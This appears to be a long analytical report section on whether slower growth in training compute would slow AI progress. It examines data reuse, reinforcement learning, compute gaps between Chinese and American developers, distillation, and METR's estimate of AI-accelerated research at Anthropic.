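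Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly measured the value of repeated text compared with new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. When models trained on little text for their size, the average value of repeats fell to half that of new text after four to five passes. With ten or more times as much training per parameter, it took about ten passes to fall that far.

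With a fixed amount of unique text, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Eventually neither a larger model nor more passes helped. On the fitted curve for 500 million unique tokens, the best result came at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and more compute beyond that point made the model worse.

That limit applies to one training recipe, and better methods can get more out of the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) presents regularisation, which discourages memorisation, as another way to use extra compute on fixed data. Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a regularisation technique, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

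### Why slower compute growth would ease the data shortage

If a developer trains on *r* tokens per parameter, the text it needs follows from the formula for training compute:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D* and *N* = *D* ÷ *r*, so *D* = √(*r* × *C* ÷ 6)

Four times as much compute requires twice as much text. The amount of text needed grows 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold, but only 18 percent a year when compute grows 40 percent.

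Developers do not publish how many unique tokens they have collected, so Vladimir Nesov assumes 200 trillion in one example. Nesov also assumes that the largest training runs for 2026 models used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and that a mixture-of-experts model should train on 120 tokens for each parameter it uses to process a token. Such a run would need about 160 trillion tokens, which is most of the assumed supply.

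The table extends this example by five years. Nesov makes up for a shortage of text equally by repeating the text and enlarging the model. For example, if a training run needs four times the available text, the developer trains on that text twice and doubles the number of parameters.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Text needed after five years (trillion tokens) | Need relative to supply | Passes over the text |
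|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 370 | 1.9× | 1.4 |
| 1.8× | 700 | 3.5× | 1.9 |
| 3× | 2,500 | 13× | 3.5 |
| 5× | 9,000 | 45× | 6.7 |

If compute grows 40 to 80 percent a year, developers would not complete a second pass through the training text within five years, and in experiments second passes have been nearly as good as new text. With fivefold growth, they would need almost seven passes, and much of the additional compute would go into repeats that add little. Slower compute growth would therefore slow progress less than the difference in compute suggests.

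The shortage may also be further away than Nesov assumes. By the same formula, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, needs 45 trillion tokens. If compute grew 40 percent a year, that requirement would take almost nine years to reach 200 trillion, compared with less than two years if compute grew fivefold annually.

Text written by AI models could add to the supply of training text, but the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment did not test this. Other kinds of training data may be scarcer than text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether developers would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow accelerating progress but probably not stop it.

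### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which none of these experiments covered. In the most common version, a model attempts mathematics or programming tasks and receives a reward when a program confirms that the answer is right. The model learns little until it succeeds occasionally. If it solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, the developer has to run 10,000 attempts to get one success. A stronger model that succeeds once in 100 attempts produces 100 successes from the same number.

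Reinforcement learning is therefore probably scale-dependent. Forethought reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger models with longer pretraining. But nobody has published a curve of reinforcement learning's compute multiplier against scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Measuring this curve would be difficult because the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

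In 2025, Nesov raised the possibility that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable at tasks they could already solve with many attempts. In the research Nesov cited, models without this training overtook the trained ones once both had enough attempts, between 8 and 400. Better reliability would still lengthen time horizons. But if reliability were the main effect, the gains would eventually run out unless pretraining also improved.

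Developers can also improve their models without larger pretraining runs by switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this switch was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A developer whose compute grew 40 percent a year would need almost seven years to get that much more. But it can make the switch only once, and each answer then takes more compute.

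*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no strong evidence that larger models offset that cost by thinking more efficiently on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Larger models did solve harder problems, although each additional parameter helped less than the one before. If larger models are also no more efficient at ordinary work, cheaper thinking has to come mainly from better chips and software. Customers who pay by the token cover the cost of longer answers, but the developer has to pay for the long answers a model produces during reinforcement learning.

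### From small experiments to frontier models

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times larger than the largest runs in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment and about 500 million times larger than Gundlach and colleagues' largest, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Small errors in a curve become very large when it is extrapolated that far, so the multipliers from these experiments should not be read as forecasts for frontier models.

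The general patterns are more likely to carry over. Several studies found that improvements overlap, that repeated text loses value and that some methods help more as compute grows. But the experiments measured pretraining or simple benchmarks, while time horizons depend on long tasks and on reinforcement learning. The results make it likely that slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress, but they cannot show by how much.

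Developers are in a better position than outside researchers to find out. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has objected to Josephson's conclusion, arguing that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading developer may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent methods. A developer limited by revenue could keep running experiments of this size. Its predictions might even improve, because each new model would be only slightly larger than the last. But it would take longer to discover methods that work only at sizes nobody has tried.

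## Comparisons between developers with more and less compute

Besides running small experiments, researchers can study the effect of compute by comparing developers that have different amounts of it. Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet on most measures their models trail by less than a year. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI although it had spent less than half as much on cloud compute. Both cases are weaker evidence than they seem that slower compute growth would slow AI progress only a little, mainly because developers that are behind can copy those that are ahead.

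### How much compute Chinese developers have

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers also use Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad, so estimates of their compute depend on what researchers count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
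|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second estimate, based on how much compute China's models need for training and inference, came to nearly the same total. That total is about 14 percent of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share at about 10 percent of all compute since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5 percent, but leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

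Many developers share this compute. DeepSeek, one of the best known, has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting described by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. If each counts as one H100, OpenAI had almost 90 times as much at the end of 2025. According to the minutes, DeepSeek also gets comparable results with a twentieth of the computing power of leading American companies, though this figure may refer only to training. Neither DeepSeek nor its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. But Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the comments spread online.

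Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. According to the minutes, DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if all of the $7.4 billion it had just raised went to compute.

The growth of Chinese compute is harder to estimate than its level. China's share of the world's chips has been falling, and the world's stock tripled in 2025, so the compute that Chinese companies legally own probably grew less than threefold. Compute from other sources, such as smuggling, may have grown faster. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in 140,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025. Most of DeepSeek's chips had arrived in the two months before the meeting, so its compute had more than doubled. Although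 DeepSeek had little compute, it is therefore not an example of slow compute growth.

Growth in Chinese AI chip production may still slow. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In that case, if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's would grow by only about 25 percent a year.

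### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap range from three months to a year and a half. Epoch AI compares models on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contains the company's own assessment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute for open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese.

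| Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Chinese models on Epoch AI's index since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models on the same index since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Open-weight models, British estimate | 4–7, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own reasoning tests | about 3–6 |
| DeepSeek overall, unconfirmed minutes | 12–18 |

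Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's.

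Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is similarly uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that the model ranked first in a comparison of website code but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath, where the best American models solved close to 90 percent. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

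The gap between American and Chinese models has probably narrowed somewhat since 2024, at least on public tests. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. But scores converge on any test that both sides have nearly solved, so a smaller percentage does not necessarily mean a shorter lag. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interprets CAISI's results as a sign that Chinese models are losing ground. Release dates can also hide part of the gap. Anthropic, for example, was using its Mythos model internally in February 2026, two months before outsiders could try it.

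Even a constant lag would be notable, because a developer that stays seven months behind the leader is improving just as fast, however much compute it has.

### What lag the difference in compute should produce

The growth model and the Llama and Qwen test give estimates of how far behind a developer with a twentieth of the leaders' compute should be. Historically, time horizons doubled about each time compute doubled. A 20-fold difference in compute is 4.3 doublings, so the developer's time horizon should be 4.3 doublings shorter. If the developer had the same algorithms as the leaders and differed only in training compute, the gap would be two doublings, based on the measured slope of 0.454.

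| Assumption | Lag if horizons double every 7 months | Lag if they double every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms depend on the developer's own compute | 30 months | 18 months |
| Algorithms are as good as the leaders' | 14 months | 8 months |

Most estimates of the actual lag are much closer to the bottom row. The comparison is rough because the 20-fold figure comes from the unconfirmed minutes and the estimated lags mostly come from tests other than METR's. A fivefold difference in compute would roughly halve every number in the table. Still, the comparison suggests that DeepSeek has used algorithms nearly as good as the leaders' despite having much less compute for experiments. It must have found them with little compute or copied them.

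### Copying and independent progress

Developers copy mainly by reading published research and by training a model on the outputs of a better one, which researchers call distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security reports. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

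Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusations of distillation. American developers block many requests for help with attacks, so a company that collected their models' answers would find few examples of hacking to learn from. But Moonshot may have just put less work into hacking. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that distillation explains part of the model's performance but nowhere near all of it. scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of Moonshot's progress therefore came from building a larger model, which usually takes more compute.

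Chinese developers have also found important ways to reduce computation and memory use themselves. When V4 Pro works with a million tokens of text, it needs 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor and a tenth of the memory for the text it has already processed. Brendan Burke, an analyst Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks Chinese developers turned to such methods because compute was scarce, while American developers at first relied on using more of it.

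DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can use them too, and some may have more to gain than others. Epoch AI found that the wait for a first response grows almost in proportion to the input's length for two recent Claude models, but with the square of the length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In a general slowdown, leading developers would have a stronger reason to adopt compute-saving methods like these, which would make up for some of the missing compute.

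Efficiency has not removed DeepSeek's need for compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer training operations, and announces larger training runs to address this. In the minutes, Liang attributes all differences in talent, models and applications to computing power.

According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which comes from an unconfirmed recording, Liang told investors that DeepSeek lacked both chips and high-quality data labelled by people. Half of its core researchers were working on the data, and he thought that time, rather than money or chips, limited this work. If he is right, some of the lag would remain even if DeepSeek had as many chips as OpenAI.

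### Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, and its models were about as good as OpenAI's. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 74.0 percent on the programming test Deep-SWE and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0 percent.

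The difference in compute was smaller than the bills suggest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic had about 1.4, a lead equal to only about three months of OpenAI's growth. The figure for Anthropic comes from OpenAI, which was promoting its lead in compute to investors, as Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI therefore had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and if it did, the true difference was even smaller.

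The two companies were even closer in research compute. OpenAI, which serves around a billion users, used about half of its compute for research in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its compute budget on research. If we apply these shares to the end-of-year estimates, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic had about 720,000, or four fifths as much. If we start from the cloud bills instead, Anthropic had about half as much research compute as OpenAI.

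Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing faster, about fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold. The company that caught up therefore had less compute but faster growth, as we would expect if growth in compute drives progress. Progress may also have driven the growth in compute, since better models brought in the revenue that paid for more chips.

Meta looks like a stronger counterexample. Its models were not the best, although it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 1.7 million OpenAI rented. Its AI laboratory probably used only about 1 million of them, and Meta did not make the laboratory a priority until late that year, when Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages. But the laboratory still had almost as much compute as Anthropic, so the difference between their models must come mostly from staff, data, methods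 or how long each had been building up its research.

xAI is often cited as a company with plenty of chips and no lead to show for it. But in total it had only about half as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Its decision to lease the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in 2026 suggests that the chips were worth more to a developer with more customers, not that they were useless for research.

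The five largest American developers differ too little in compute for a strong test. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as xAI, or one and a half doublings. Even if horizons were proportional to compute, xAI would be only 6 to 11 months behind, and differences in staff or data could easily offset or double that lag. By contrast, if compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, developers would have about 73 times less after five years than on the old trend. DeepSeek's 20-fold deficit corresponds to about three and a half years of such a slowdown, so the Chinese case is more relevant, even though the data on it are poorer.

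### When every developer slows down at once

Copying makes the Chinese case a poor guide to a general slowdown. Suppose the leaders' time horizon doubles every seven months and a follower matches each of their models eight months later. The follower's horizon then also doubles every seven months, even if its own compute hardly grows. If the leaders' doubling time rose to 25 months, the follower's progress would slow to the same rate eight months later, unless it could overtake them.

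The implications of Chinese developers' success therefore depend on how much they copied. If they found most of their algorithms themselves with little compute, leading developers could do the same in a slowdown, and horizons might double about every 10 months with compute growing 40 percent a year. If they copied nearly everything, their success is no evidence of how algorithms would improve without growing compute, and a doubling time of 25 months remains possible. The savings in DeepSeek V4 are evidence against a doubling time near 25 months, but the evidence of large-scale distillation makes one near 10 months doubtful too.

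Leading developers could still copy one another, as they do now. Copying spreads discoveries faster but does not replace the experiments that produce them. If compute grew slowly everywhere, the whole industry would have fewer experiments to learn from than if compute had kept growing at its earlier rate.

A follower's success understates the damage that a general chip shortage would do, but one company's decline after losing access to chips could exaggerate it. A developer that falls behind its rivals can lose customers and researchers to them, which leaves it with less revenue to pay for compute. When all developers slow down together, customers have no better model to switch to.

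If progress slowed generally, the lag between leaders and followers would offer some evidence of whether followers mainly need time to copy or mainly lack compute. If they mainly need time, they would stay about eight months behind. Their horizons would then be about 80 percent as long as the leaders' if horizons doubled every 25 months, compared with 45 percent when horizons double every seven months. If followers mainly lack compute, they would stay about two doublings behind, and the lag would grow to about four years.

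A test of how much copying matters may come sooner, because American companies and agencies are trying to stop distillation. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and named this crackdown and export controls among the reasons. A wider gap would therefore not by itself show whether the cause was a shortage of chips or less access to the outputs of American models.

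## Evidence on whether AI researchers can replace compute growth

If every developer's compute grew slowly at once, none could maintain its pace by copying a leader. But AI systems could do more of the research. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, whereas a developer can start more copies of a model as soon as it has chips to run them on. If these AI researchers found better algorithms fast enough, progress might not slow. Anthropic's models already seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI help. It is less clear whether such help can make up for slower compute growth or only makes better use of plentiful compute.

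### Labour and compute as substitutes

Suppose a developer has enough researchers to produce 100 ideas a week and enough chips to test 100. If every idea needs its own test, doubling the number of researchers only adds 100 untested ideas a week. If the additional researchers can instead design tests that need less computing power, or work out in advance which ideas will fail, the developer makes more discoveries with the same chips.

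Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily a producer swaps one input for another when their relative price changes. If compute becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to labour and a developer responds by using about 5 percent less compute per researcher, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of 0 means research requires labour and compute in a fixed proportion.

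The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same compute, if the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no limit |

With ten times the labour, elasticities of substitution between labour and compute of 0.8 and 1 give similar results, but with unlimited labour, only the elasticity of 0.8 implies a ceiling. Evidence from the early stages of automation is therefore of little use for predicting the later ones.

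Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that compute would not hold AI researchers back until late in such an acceleration, because they could run smaller experiments and choose them better. Josephson thinks this depends on how easily AI can find the methods that work only at large scale, since these produced most of the past gains.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would make compute easy to replace. But experiments at the scale of the leading models also became more expensive, because the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate fell to about zero.

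The same records support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with the models to remain useful. The records also cover only four companies, whose staff and compute grew together.

### Progress with a tenth of the compute

The AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate its own development, can also be used to estimate how much compute matters. In 2026 its modellers used it to compare two developers that reach the same level of capability and then stop adding compute and labour. One keeps all its research compute and the other keeps a tenth. The cut applies equally to experiments, to the AI agents that do research and to the final training of new models.

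The modellers first had to change the simulation so that a better algorithm improves only the training that comes after it. Models of this kind usually multiply all the compute a developer has ever used for training by the quality of its current algorithms. That exaggerates the effect of a compute cut if the cut also applies to past training, since the developer still has its best model. If the cut leaves past training untouched, the effect comes out too small, because every new algorithm then improves training runs that ended years ago.

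Progress in this version falls to a tenth of its earlier rate immediately after the cut and then partly recovers. In the long run, the developer with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and better algorithms are harder to find. The equations lead to

slowdown = (*r* × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

where *r* is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the formula that Tadepalli took from Ryan Greenblatt, research effort depends on compute to the power of 0.45, so a tenfold cut gives *r* = 10^0.45 = 2.8. If β is 1, progress becomes

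√(2.8 × 10) = 5.3 times slower

Progress would be only 2.8 times slower if improvements never got harder to find, and ten times slower if they got harder extremely quickly.

The full simulation gave a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The result hardly depended on how capable AI was when the cut came. When the cut came two years before AI could take over all coding, the median was about fivefold.

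The modellers' main simplification is to treat all of AI development as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the modellers think the true slowdown would be somewhat larger than they estimate. They also assume that compute has the same effect on research over a tenfold range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. Another important input comes from a poll of AI researchers.

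The result is only partial evidence that AI researchers cannot substitute for compute, because the simulation already assumes that experiments strongly limit research. It does show that, under this assumption, if a developer lost most of its chips, AI researchers would not make up for the loss.

A slowdown in compute growth would open the same gap gradually. If a developer's compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, after 2.7 years it would have a tenth of the compute it would have had on the old trend. The gap at any given level of capability would be smaller, because a developer that reaches that level later has had more time to add chips.

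### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on AI researchers at work is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

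The published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results for Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that explanation harder to defend.

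METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes contributed in late 2025, when progress first sped up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

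Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure without the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. The same evidence might show whether labour had replaced compute. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Halfway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

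In a public document in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

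A change in method can also produce an acceleration of this size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 percent to April 2024, when developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI researchers almost certainly did not cause that earlier acceleration. METR's comparison period begins at almost the same time, so the new acceleration is an increase over a pace that was already high.

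### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour has to increase by the square of that factor. Allowing for some uncertainty about the acceleration, Cotra estimates that labour must increase four- to ninefold. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, she thinks the necessary speed-up may by now be about tenfold.

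The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. It assumes that training compute directly produced 46 percent of past progress, as the Llama and Qwen test implies, and that compute for experiments stays on its earlier trend. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Acceleration of overall progress | Acceleration of algorithms | Labour needed, elasticity 0.5 | Labour needed, elasticity 0.8 | Labour needed, elasticity 1 |
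|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 3.5× | 2.6× | 2.4× |
| 1.4× | 1.7× | 6.7× | 3.3× | 3.0× |
| 2× | 2.9× | impossible | 12× | 8× |
| 3× | 4.7× | impossible | 61× | 22× |

If AI labour alone doubled the pace, the elasticity cannot be 0.5, because at that value no amount of labour could have doubled it. But METR's lower figures of 1.3 and 1.4 fit every elasticity in the table.

Measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers could narrow this down, but most of the available evidence is opinion. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold speed-up with the company's internal models, which would fit an elasticity of 0.8 at least as well as an elasticity of 1. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, in which the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers also produced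 eight times as much code per day in the second quarter, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt describes what a literal fourfold gain would require. AI would have to help as much as giving every technical employee four hours of working time for each hour that passes, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the AI systems of the time were this useful.

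The amount of code may also be a poor measure of researchers' output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that AI sped up the other work too or that much of the new code adds little. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. His estimate is below Cotra's range, and others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

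### How much of the speed-up came from compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their developer has a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips, because otherwise they would have to wait to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute both triple, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent.

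Applying this to METR's estimate attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. The other 20 percent is unexplained. Staff comments to METR support the general idea. One researcher described being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

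To get more research compute, Anthropic has to outbid other buyers or divert chips from serving customers, so the weak point is the assumption that the price per chip stays constant. Tadepalli calculates that AI could be credited with the full 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. METR may also have credited AI with the effect of the extra compute, reasoning that this compute became useful only once AI could run enough experiments to use it.

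Anthropic's accounts do not show as large an increase in research compute as Tadepalli's argument requires. For algorithms to improve almost three times as fast, both labour and research compute would have had to rise to almost three times their earlier trend. But Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and the share for research rose only from about 60 percent in 2025 to perhaps two thirds in early 2026. Anthropic could have moved chips from large training runs to experiments, which outsiders would not see.

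The same figures are a problem for the proportional-growth model. In that model, doubling the pace of progress requires squaring the yearly growth of research compute, so fourfold growth would have had to become 16-fold. If we start instead from the 2.7-fold rise in Anthropic's reported spending in 2025, growth would still have had to reach 7.3-fold. Spending did jump in the third quarter of 2026, but mostly too late to affect the models METR examined. If METR's estimate is roughly right, compute growth alone does not explain Anthropic's progress over the last year.

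The forecasts in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* apply only while compute, rather than human or AI labour, limits research, so this does not refute the model. Anthropic began using AI researchers while its compute was growing fourfold a year, so they always had more chips for their experiments. Its experience therefore does not show that progress would continue with little new compute. A developer whose compute grew by only 40 percent would soon learn whether AI researchers could sustain progress without so many new chips.

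### The compute that AI researchers use

AI researchers that write code or read results run on chips that could otherwise be used to test ideas, train a new model or serve customers. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described software that lets the company switch chips between these uses, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

Automation could therefore make research *more* dependent on compute. With human researchers, doubling the research compute speeds up progress by 37 percent in Greenblatt's formula. If AI agents did all the work, doubling it would double both the agents and the experiments, and research would go twice as fast:

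2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

Slow compute growth would then limit the supply of both researchers and experiments. Better chips and software would offset some of the slowdown. At the rate of improvement Li measured, the same share of a developer's chips could run about 2.5 times as many agents each year as the year before, even if compute grew by only 40 percent.

We can put this into the version of the proportional-growth model that includes researchers. In that version, the elasticity is 1, labour has about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, and a lasting 1 percent increase in research inputs eventually improves algorithms by 0.95 percent, the estimate for OpenAI. For the table, we assume that growth in research compute slows from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and that before the slowdown staff grew 1.6-fold a year and the time horizon doubled every seven months.

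| Yearly growth in research labour | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.6× (OpenAI's past staff growth) | 18 months |
| 2.5× (agents on a constant share of chips) | 13 months |
| 5× | 9 months |
| 10× | 7 months |
| 20× | under 6 months |

Research labour would have to grow about tenfold every year to keep the old doubling time of seven months. These values imply that training compute directly produced about 64 percent of past progress. If it produced only 46 percent, as the Llama and Qwen test implies, labour would have to grow only about fivefold a year. Adding more agents would not be enough to achieve either rate, but the agents would also become more capable, and better algorithms would let each one run on fewer chips. Tenfold growth for a year or two is therefore conceivable. The table is optimistic if the elasticity is below 1, because labour then matters less the more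 of it a developer has. In that case, the doubling time would eventually rise to about 20 months, however many agents there were.

A developer also gives up revenue when it runs AI researchers on computing power that could serve customers. A gigawatt serving Anthropic's customers earns about five times its cost on average, and that money could pay for more chips. The developer gives up much less if its revenue has stopped growing because customers do not want more tokens. It can then run AI researchers on capacity that would have earned little, as long as it can still pay for the chips.

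Successful research would in turn increase revenue. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. If AI researchers keep making models more useful, they could delay the revenue limit for as long as factories have more chips to sell. Once factories have no more to sell, additional revenue mainly raises the price of compute.

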